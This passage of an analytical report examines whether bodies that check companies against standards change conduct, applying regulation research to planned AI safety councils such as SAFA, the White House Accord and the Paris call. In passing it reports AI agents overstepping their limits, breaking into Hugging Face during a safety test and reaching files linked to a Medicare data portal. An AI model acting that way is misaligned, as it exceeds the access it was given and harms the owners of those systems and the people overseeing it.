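# Whether bodies that administer standards can change the practices they oversee, and what this means for AI safety councils

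## What these bodies do, and the AI councils now being built

Many industries have an organisation that inspects companies but is not a government regulator. In the United States, the Joint Commission inspects hospitals and decides whether to accredit them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, sends engineers to review nuclear plants. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) examines stockbrokers. Staff at all three compare a member's practices, or the documents describing them, with a written standard. A standards-administering body is an organisation whose main task is this kind of checking, whether or not it wrote the standard itself.

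Researchers who study regulation have long disagreed about what checking organizations against standards achieves. Some think it mostly changes documents, others think it changes conduct even without a threat behind it, and others think it works only when someone with power acts on the results. The disagreement took on practical importance for artificial intelligence in 2026, when company heads, the White House and a group of governments each proposed arrangements for checking frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these arrangements would be AI safety councils, meaning standing bodies that check or advise AI companies on safety and draw their members from at least two of industry, government and civil society. Others include only companies or only civil servants, and a few are not bodies at all.

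### Five jobs

Holding a company to a standard takes five separate jobs:

- writing the standard
- checking whether a company meets it
- accrediting the checkers, which means deciding who is competent and independent enough to check
- publishing what the checkers found
- punishing companies that fail

One organisation can do all five, but often several share them. One example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization writes the standard but does not certify companies. Private audit firms visit companies and issue certificates. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, examine the audit firms. Any punishment comes mostly from customers, who drop suppliers that have lost their certificates.

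A body that administers a standard checks compliance with it, and sometimes also accredits or publishes. A body that only checks has to use the standard it is given. If the standard requires only that a company have a testing policy, an honest inspector will pass a company that has one but never follows it. The fault lies with whoever wrote the requirement, not with the inspector.

Some governments' plans for AI already separate these jobs. Australian ministers proposed a new regulator after an OpenAI agent got into files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Legislation would set the duties, the regulator would enforce them, and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The duties would include letting outsiders evaluate models and disclosing rogue behaviour quickly, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. California law gives the state part of the accrediting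 job, which is to designate outside assessors called independent verification organisations. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, also treated the jobs as separate in a speech in Singapore in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must* reports that he asked for minimum testing standards comparable to those in accounting, certified auditors, and a permanent incident reporting system.

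### Policy, practice and results

A check might change a company's policy, its practice or its results. For example, a rule that a company must test every model before release might change its policy, so that its published safety framework promises testing. The rule might change practice, meaning what staff do from day to day, so that engineers test the version that will ship, early enough for a bad score to delay the launch. Or it might change results, so that fewer released models help somebody break into a hospital's network.

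Researchers call a gap between these levels decoupling, and it can occur in two places. A company's practice may not match its sound policy, because it skips the tests it promised, tests an early version of the model, or sends the scores to managers who have already fixed the launch date. A company may also test every model exactly as it promised and gain little, because the tests do not measure the danger.

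A case from July 2026 comes close to the second kind of gap. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. A company could fully obey a rule about testing before release and still cause this harm, because the harm happened during testing.

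The three levels also differ in how easily an outsider can see them. Anyone can read a policy in an afternoon. An inspector needs logs, staff interviews and a way to confirm which version of the model the engineers tested in order to see practice. Results may take years to show, and very rare disasters may never produce enough cases to measure them. An inspector with little time will therefore tend to look at policy, unless the standard requires more.

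### The Hassabis proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation. An industry funds this kind of organisation, which writes and enforces rules for the industry's firms. A federal regulator oversees FINRA. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the AI version would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

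TechCentral, a South African news site, reports that the body would test models for dangerous abilities in cyber attack and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The rules would cover every frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. The proposal therefore describes an AI safety council, but it reserves no seats for organisations that represent consumers, workers or the wider public.

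Although Hassabis called it a standards body, most of its work would be checking. It would also write the tests, and in the later phase its verdict would determine who could sell, so it would do three of the five jobs.

The companies had their own reason to want this. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had put two Anthropic models under export controls within days of their launch, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide for two weeks. TechCentral reports that, according to Anthropic, the negotiation that ended the episode had no rules or protocol to follow. A published test with a known pass mark protects a company from that sort of surprise, even if it doesn't make the models safer. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, raised a related worry that a process confined to the companies would solve their problems and let governments appear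 to be acting.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all welcomed the proposal, which Musk saw as a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, modeled on the one that oversees aviation. Hassabis hoped to have the body he proposed running before the end of the year.

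### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan that followed left out the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, the planned body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

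The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the plan changed because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. SAFA would therefore copy FINRA without the federal regulator that oversees FINRA. Based on the membership described in the reports, SAFA is run entirely by industry and is not an AI safety council.

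SAFA's planned tasks cover more of the five jobs than Hassabis's sketch did. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific requirements. That last task may matter most for practice, because an auditor can check almost nothing about a promise to "test for serious risks" until somebody specifies which tests to run, on which version of the model, and when.

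The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave them to the US government's testing centre, which some members think has too few resources for the job. It also has not decided how membership would work. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, yet Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round. Nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

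Two objections concern the founders' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He questioned who should write the rules for AI and in whose interest, not whether AI needs them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation as their answer to public concern, whether or not it solves anything. If that is right, decoupling can begin when a body is founded.

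The better evidence suggests that the three companies have not formally launched SAFA, although at least one news aggregator has reported that they have. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, relied on people familiar with the matter and described a plan that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan, writing four days later, also called it a plan and noted that her outlet had not verified it. The leadership was also unsettled: 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies were approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive, while 李 reports that some of the people under discussion had not yet heard from the group.

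No later source points to a launch. In a blog post published after 22 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still argued that developers should agree on common safety standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, which describes the post, mentions no body that already administers such standards. As of early December 2026, then, SAFA is still a plan, and its name is provisional. The companies' target date has not yet passed, so this could change within weeks.

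### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and creates no council. The signatories agreed to control themselves and to bring in an outside auditor.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, which CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls, and each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

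Under this timetable, a company hires its auditor up to a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The company may want the auditor's help in drafting controls, but the auditor would then be checking the company against standards it helped write. The phrase "internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six companies could all pass their audits while doing different things, and outsiders could not compare them. The White House statement, as CNA summarises it, does not mention publishing the auditors' findings or accrediting the auditors.

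The Accord covers Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had opposed a new regulator. It also concerns internal controls, which apply before a model is released and while staff use it in-house. The Hugging Face break-in happened at that stage.

### The Paris call

Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video, and the meeting produced a joint declaration. Published lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United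 Kingdom. It lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and no civil society organisations. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which would explain the added governments but not the missing company and organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared.

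The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian text leaves the word out.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository for non-sensitive findings, and better sharing of warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

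The text is less demanding about outside checking. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets some evaluators in can keep that promise without changing what it does. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and does not set up a standing body. Libnanews (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. On incidents, the signatories agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

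### The government testing institutes

Of all the arrangements, the government institutes are the ones already testing frontier models. The idea came out of the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, in the Hindustan Times, describes Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as probably the most capable in the world. UK AISI works with Google DeepMind and other developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Singapore's institute, founded in 2024, tests models for data leaks, fraud, harmful content and cybersecurity threats, and checks whether safety filters work in languages other than English. India announced an institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026.

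These institutes examine models and develop methods for doing so, but they do not certify companies. Testing a model can show that it will help with a cyber attack if asked in the right way, but not whether the company's staff test every model or whether a manager listened when they found a problem. The institutes therefore learn more about the models a company produces than about how it works. They belong to governments, and neither companies nor civil society groups have seats on them.

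### Two earlier councils

Mixed councils for AI existed before 2026. The US Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 with 22 initial members. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, along with public officials, academics and the leaders of civil rights and digital rights groups. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board, that recommended who should do what to keep AI safe in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. In January 2025, under the new administration, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, which also ended the board.

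The Partnership on AI has lasted longer. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and universities and civil society groups soon joined. It still publishes voluntary guidance, for example on synthetic media and on releasing large models, but it does not inspect its members. One member, the digital rights group Access Now, resigned in 2020 and wrote that it had not seen the partnership change the attitudes of the member companies. This is the judgment of a single disappointed member, and the partnership has produced no inspection reports to check it against.

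The table shows who does which job in each arrangement. A dash means the published accounts name nobody for that job. There is no column for punishment because only the Hassabis proposal includes a consequence for failing.

| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Checks | Accredits checkers | Publishes findings | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis proposal | The new body | The new body | – | – | No seats of its own; independent experts in the majority |
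| SAFA (planned) | SAFA | Third parties, perhaps SAFA too | SAFA | – | None |
| White House Accord | Apparently each company | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | – | – | None |
| Paris call | Signatories jointly, national authorities | Independent evaluators | – | Shared public repository | Four signatories on one list, none on the other |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Own test methods | The institute | – | Some test results | None |
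| Homeland Security board (2024–25) | Advice only | Nobody | – | – | Yes |
| Partnership on AI (since 2016) | Guidance only | Nobody | – | – | Yes |

Only two councils gave civil society a seat, and neither did any checking. The institutes that do check have no outside members. No AI safety council in the full sense has yet inspected a frontier AI company, so most evidence on how such inspection affects a company has to come from other industries.

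## The view that checking changes documents more than conduct

Some researchers expect little from outside checks because they think a company can pass every inspection and still work much as it did before. They give four reasons, from sociology, accounting, international relations and political science. The reasons are independent, so a body that administers standards could avoid one problem and still face the others.

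### Structures adopted for appearance

Modern organisations have many departments, programmes and written procedures. Sociologists long explained these as efficient, because complicated work needs coordination and formal structure provides it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) doubted this explanation because researchers who studied organisations up close kept finding that the formal structure did not match how people worked. People often broke rules and often did not carry out decisions, and inspection systems were too vague to coordinate much.

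Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions and public opinion come to treat certain structures as the proper way to handle a problem. They call these shared beliefs "myths", meaning that people accept the structure as right without asking whether it works. An organisation that adopts the structure looks responsible and modern, and this legitimacy brings in resources and helps it survive, even if the structure does nothing for its work. In one of their examples, once the law and the public treat safety as a job for trained specialists with a set programme, organisations hire the specialists and set up the programme.

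Outside rules often conflict with doing the work efficiently. An organisation that wants both legitimacy and efficiency keeps the formal structure for outsiders to see, while staff do the work in their own way. Close inspection would expose the difference, so such organisations replace it with what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". If they are right, companies will welcome inspectors who read documents and resist those who watch people work.

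An AI company that publishes a safety framework, appoints a head of safety and joins a standards body could gain legitimacy as soon as it announces these steps, before its engineers have changed anything. The person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised the same worry about SAFA, the industry's planned standards body.

Some gaps between policy and practice are unintentional, though Meyer and Rowan's theory can make every gap sound like a deception. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. They found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the rest of the firm, some gaps were intentional and others emerged without being planned.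 The difference matters to a checking body because a head office may be glad to learn from an inspector that its policy has not reached the engineers, but will try to hide a gap it arranged.

The best reply to Meyer and Rowan is that words adopted for show can later bind the people who adopted them. If a company writes a testing policy to impress outsiders, an engineer who wants to delay a launch can still cite it, and a journalist can compare it with what the company did. Meyer and Rowan themselves list the courts' definitions of negligence among the forces that hold formal structures in place, so a company that ignores its own procedure may have to explain why to a judge. A safety department created for show also employs people who chose safety as a career, and some of them will want to do the job.

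This reply is weaker when a company's promises are vague, because the engineer then has nothing to cite, and when its practice is secret, because nobody can compare it with the policy. The reply is stronger where inspectors observe the work, as nuclear power's peer reviewers do, than where they read what the company sends them.

### Compliance that misses the goal

A company that does everything it promised may still fail to make anyone safer. Later researchers call this gap means–ends decoupling, a term they took from Bromley and Powell's (2012) *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, which reconsidered what decoupling means. They use "policy–practice decoupling" for the gap between a company's policy and its practice.

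Bromley and Powell argued that demands for accountability and transparency put growing pressure on organisations to follow their own policies. A checking body adds to that pressure and may close the gap between policy and practice. It does much less to close the gap between means and ends, because an inspector compares practice with the standard and has no reason to ask whether the standard serves its purpose.

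Closing one gap may even widen the other. Wijen's paper on sustainability standards, to which Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) responded in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, described a trade-off between compliance and achievement in fields that outsiders find hard to see into. AI testing could easily involve the same trade-off. If a standard requires every company to put the same list of questions to its model, an inspector can verify this quickly, but a company whose model is dangerous in some new way will learn little from the list. If the standard instead requires each company to test for whatever is most dangerous about its own model, it comes closer to the goal, but the inspector has to judge whether the company picked the right danger, and the company can dispute that judgment.

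In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power (1999), a professor of accounting, explained how the things an auditor can check come to replace the things that matter. He traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. According to LSE, where he works, Power found that direct governance had given way to indirect governance through regulatory bodies and organisations' own internal controls. Because auditors of those controls need something to examine, organisations introduced numerical measures of performance, which then shaped how they thought about performance. Power concluded that people ask more of audits than audits can deliver, and that audits often harm organisations by imposing values of their own.

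The White House Accord follows this pattern closely. The auditor that each company hires can confirm that a control exists and that staff recorded using it. It is much harder to find out whether the control would stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers, and an auditor could sign off without trying.

Advocates of AI auditing share some of this worry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) came out in January, months before the plan for an industry body, so it was not a comment on SAFA. It calls for outside auditors to have deep access to companies' private information, and says outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". It also lists keeping auditing from becoming "a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges. Of the paper's four levels of assurance, the best current practice reaches only the lowest,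 where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

Power has since softened the argument. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discussed critics who asked how the effects he had described persist and change. His answer is a model of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace what happened. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) argued that producing these records trains people to continue producing them, which would explain why auditing keeps spreading. The model also led him to conclude that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and may add value. For example, an engineer who has to record the reason for skipping a test might decide to run it.

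A well-chosen checkable requirement can also serve the goal well. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe an international organisation's attempts to stop tankers from dumping oil at sea. From 1954 to 1978 it limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and ships discharged roughly three to thirty times the limit. It then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. An inspector can see a tank in port, and a ship that never puts ballast water in its oil tanks has much less oily water to dump. For AI, a rule that test computers be disconnected from the internet is closer to the tanker rule than a required test score is, because the disconnection itself prevents some of the harm.

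To address the problem, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers, protect those measures from gaming, and withdraw a finding once the facts behind it change. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a similar change in research on corporate responsibility, with researchers studying how companies' activities affect the environment and society, and not only whether companies carry them out. Both proposals take more work than checking a document, and both require someone to know what the goal looks like in practice, but nobody has much experience with the rarest and worst AI accidents.

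### Standards that ask for little

Downs and colleagues told the tanker story as part of an argument about treaties. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars, whom they call the managerial school, had found that states generally keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment is mostly unnecessary. These scholars attributed most violations to unclear texts, a lack of money or skill, or upheavals nobody controlled, and their remedy was to talk, help and make behaviour more visible. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but did not think this showed that punishment was mostly unnecessary.

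They explain why with a story about school orchestras. To find out whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm, a school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which agreements to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the agreement was easy to keep.

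To compare agreements fairly, one has to know how far each requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation. A treaty that limits pollution to the level already expected has no depth, however well its members comply.

They then use a simple model to show why a deeper agreement needs stronger enforcement. Two states each charge a tariff of 100 per cent on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain most by cheating while the other kept its promise. If one cheats, the other drops the agreement for a number of periods, T. Cheating does not pay as long as

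gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of the agreement per period × (d + d² + … + dᵀ)

where d is the value today of a benefit that arrives one period later. The model sets d at 0.95.

A deeper tariff cut raises the gain from cheating faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the punishment has to last longer. A 5 per cent cut needs two periods of punishment. Since distant losses count for less, the sum in brackets cannot exceed 19, even if the punishment lasts for ever. In the example, permanent punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 per cent, and beyond that neither state can trust the other to keep the agreement.

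To deter cheating, a penalty has to match what the cheater gains, which may be very different from the harm done to others. Expulsion from a standards body hurts a company only as much as membership was worth to it. If launching a model three months early is worth far more, the threat of expulsion will not delay the launch.

Several historical cases fit the argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, came before states ratified it. Trade rules did become much more demanding, but enforcement grew with them. Either side in a dispute could block a ruling against it under the old system, but its replacement, the World Trade Organization, made retaliation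 almost automatic. The tankers also fit, because ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine.

Three arms agreements from the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement; one of them reduced nuclear warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of the cuts might have happened without the agreements. They may be right, but an agreement's depth then depends on a guess about what would have happened without it, and a sceptic can make almost any agreement look shallow by changing that guess. They also concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have together done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution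 combined.

Meyer and Rowan expect members to fall short of what they promised, whereas Downs and colleagues expect members to keep promises that required little of them. An inspection report with no violations would count against the first prediction but fit the second.

The Paris declaration's qualified promise on independent evaluation has almost no depth in this sense for companies that already admit evaluators. SAFA's first requirements might have little more, because they would come from the companies' own voluntary promises. The founders could probably meet most of them soon, so a high pass rate in the first year would be weak evidence that SAFA had changed anything.

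A rule's depth can also differ between companies. A rule that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already follow might force a smaller developer to hire people and delay products. This gives some support to Aidan Gomez's charge of a "cartel". He has an interest too, because his company, Cohere, competes with the large developers, but he could be right that the burden would fall more heavily on smaller developers.

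A good reply to the shallow-standards argument is that what companies would do without a standard can change. If competition pushes them to test less each year, a rule that only requires them to keep testing as they do now will require more of them over time. The rule would look shallow when adopted but might still prevent considerable harm three years later. According to the tariff model, it would also need more enforcement by then, because companies would gain more by breaking it.

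### Private rules in place of law

A standards body can also affect what people outside the industry demand. In a 2019 article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business, the political economist Neil Malhotra explains that firms may do more than the law requires in order to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves and that stricter rules are unnecessary. If this works, one harm of a weak private standard is that it prevents a stronger public one.

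Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when firms restrain themselves through voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped them study the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

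The activists and officials responded this way even though one might expect them to be harder to satisfy than ordinary voters. But the experiments measured what people wanted, and a change in opinion does not always stop a bill from passing. The experiments also concerned the environment, which people have argued about for decades. Opinions on AI may be easier to change, or may depend more on the latest accident.

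Voluntary action does not always reduce the demand for law. When companies announce that they are changing a practice, public support for a law requiring the change can rise, perhaps because the announcement alerts people to the problem. The effect depends on people's politics.

Even where private rules hold back public ones, society may gain something. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Whether the savings justify the delay depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime. A year's delay matters less for slow, reversible pollution than for a technology whose abilities change greatly within a year.

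The work on treaties and the experiments together suggest that sceptics should worry most about a body that includes every AI company and asks little of any of them, because it would change practice least while doing the most to weaken demand for law. Downs and colleagues observe that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, though they do not claim to know whether states must choose between breadth and depth. Malhotra and colleagues found that private rules weaken the demand for law most when the whole industry takes part. SAFA without Meta and the open-source developers would reassure the public less, and its founders might find it easier to agree on demanding rules.

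Tom Wheeler's warning about a process confined to the companies describes this kind of substitution. SAFA's history fits it only in part, because the founders turned to a purely private body only after the plan for federal oversight had failed. A private body cannot displace a law that nobody was about to pass. It might even make a later law easier to write, because the government could take over its tests and trained auditors.

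The danger comes later, when the politics change. If a serious accident in 2027 revived the idea of a federal agency, opponents could point to SAFA's standards, qualified auditors and record of members passing audits, and say that the industry already has a system that deserves time to work.

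## The view that checking changes conduct by itself

Other researchers are more hopeful because they think companies often run avoidable risks without anyone deciding to. Nobody measured the risk, nobody was responsible for it, or staff misread an unclear rule. In such cases, an outside check could change what a company does even if nobody will punish a bad result.

### Four ways a check could change practice

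The simplest way checking can change conduct is by requiring measurement. A manager who has never asked how often engineers skip a safety test doesn't know whether there is a problem. If an auditor asks for the figure every quarter, somebody has to collect it. When the figure is bad and the problem is easy to fix, the manager has a reason to fix it before the auditor comes back.

A check can also give a mandate to staff who already wanted the change. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, describe how this happens inside governments. Officials may disagree about a treaty, but once the state has signed, following it is normal procedure. Opponents tend to argue about what the words mean, because anyone who openly proposes a violation has to persuade colleagues who take compliance for granted. Similarly, if there is no standard, a safety engineer at an AI company who wants two more weeks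 of testing has to ask for a favour. If the company has agreed to a standard that includes the test, the product manager has to explain why the company should not meet the standard.

Such a mandate may be worth less than it seems. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a missile defence in space, and Congress insisted that its tests respect the traditional reading of a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile programme, to review each proposed test against detailed internal rules. This gave lawyers a say over the engineers' work, but the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI company's safety team could similarly review every launch against an interpretation of the standard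 that no outsider has seen.

Companies can also learn from comparison with their peers. A body that examines several developers against the same standard can tell one of them that it is the only one that does not repeat its tests after every update, something it may not have known. For this to work, the body has to ask every company for the same information, which would be difficult if each company wrote its own standard, as the White House Accord seems to allow.

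Comparison can embarrass people as well as inform them, though the effect of embarrassment is hard to separate from that of threats. In 1989, members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the commercial ivory trade. Japan, a major ivory trader, could lawfully have exempted itself but joined the ban, and the head of its Environment Agency said it did so "to avoid isolation in the international community". But the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and other members had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

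Finally, people outside the company can act on published results, and public audits of face-analysis products rely on this pressure. A hospital can buy software from the developer with the better audit, an investor can ask about a bad one, and an engineer with two job offers can consider each company's results. The checking body itself punishes nobody, but losing customers over a bad result may affect a company much as a penalty would.

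### Breaking rules without meaning to

Chayes and Chayes are the best-known members of the managerial school, which favors responding to treaty violations with help and persuasion. They argue that governments rarely break a treaty because they have calculated that they would gain from doing so. Decisions take time and staff, so officials usually follow an existing rule without reassessing whether it still benefits the state. The state also helped negotiate the treaty, which therefore reflects at least some of its interests.

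They attribute most apparent violations to three other causes:

- **Ambiguity.** The words of a treaty often don't settle a particular case. The main postwar trade agreement banned import quotas, so American lawyers invented an arrangement in which Japanese steel producers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States. Whether this broke the agreement is debatable.
- **Lack of capacity.** Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of them had fully reported how much of the main ozone-destroying chemicals they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help.
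- **Time.** A government can sign a treaty in a day, but changing what power stations burn may take a decade. An observer who checks too early will find a violation where there is only a delay.

AI companies could fail a standard for similar reasons. A rule that requires testing "before release" does not make clear whether a company must test a model before its own staff use it. A small developer may have nobody who can run a difficult cybersecurity test. A large one may need months to rebuild the computer systems in which it tests its agents. A fine would do little to clarify the rule, and it might make the small developer's problem worse by taking money from a company that already has too little. An inspector who explained the rule or lent the company an expert would help more.

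Some violations are deliberate, and for these Chayes and Chayes recommend what they call jawboning. The other parties ask the suspected violator for its reasons and examine each one, clarifying the rule if it was unclear and offering help if the problem was capacity. Once no excuse is left, the violator has to comply or admit that it is breaking its word. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. It argued for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout those years but linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, so argument was not the only pressure on the Soviet Union.

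Chayes and Chayes adopt as a working assumption that states generally comply. They think neither this claim nor its rival, that states comply only when it suits them, can be tested, and they choose theirs because it draws attention to remedies other than sanctions. Downs and colleagues' objection, that states comply because they promised so little, therefore still stands. Chayes and Chayes' partial answer is that a weak agreement may lead to a stronger one. The first ozone convention, signed in 1985, required little beyond cooperation on research and policy. Two years later states agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out.

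The managerial theory probably explains a company's lapses in reporting better than its decisions about launch dates. An AI company that files an incident report late may have lacked a procedure for writing one, but a company that releases a model before its testers have finished usually does so deliberately.

### Rules that require a plan

Some regulators have tried to make firms examine their own risks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three stages at which a regulator can intervene. It can tell a firm what equipment or methods to use, limit the harm the firm may cause, or require the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for reducing them, and usually keep records. Under the third approach, management-based regulation, the firm chooses its own methods. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast this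 with treating a firm as a "black box" that merely responds to the risk of penalties.

Coglianese and Lazer recommend the approach when regulators cannot easily measure the harm and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one method to suit them all. Frontier AI fits both conditions, because no regulator can directly measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster, and a required test may be out of date within a year.

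Their explanation of why planning alone might help is economic. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a study of its production process will reveal a way to save $1 million, and a 90 per cent chance that it will reveal nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average. If it costs $150,000, the firm won't carry it out. If the law requires the study anyway, a firm that finds the saving will make the change without any further pressure. In general, a planning requirement is enough when

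expected gain from the plan < cost of planning, but actual gain from carrying it out > 0

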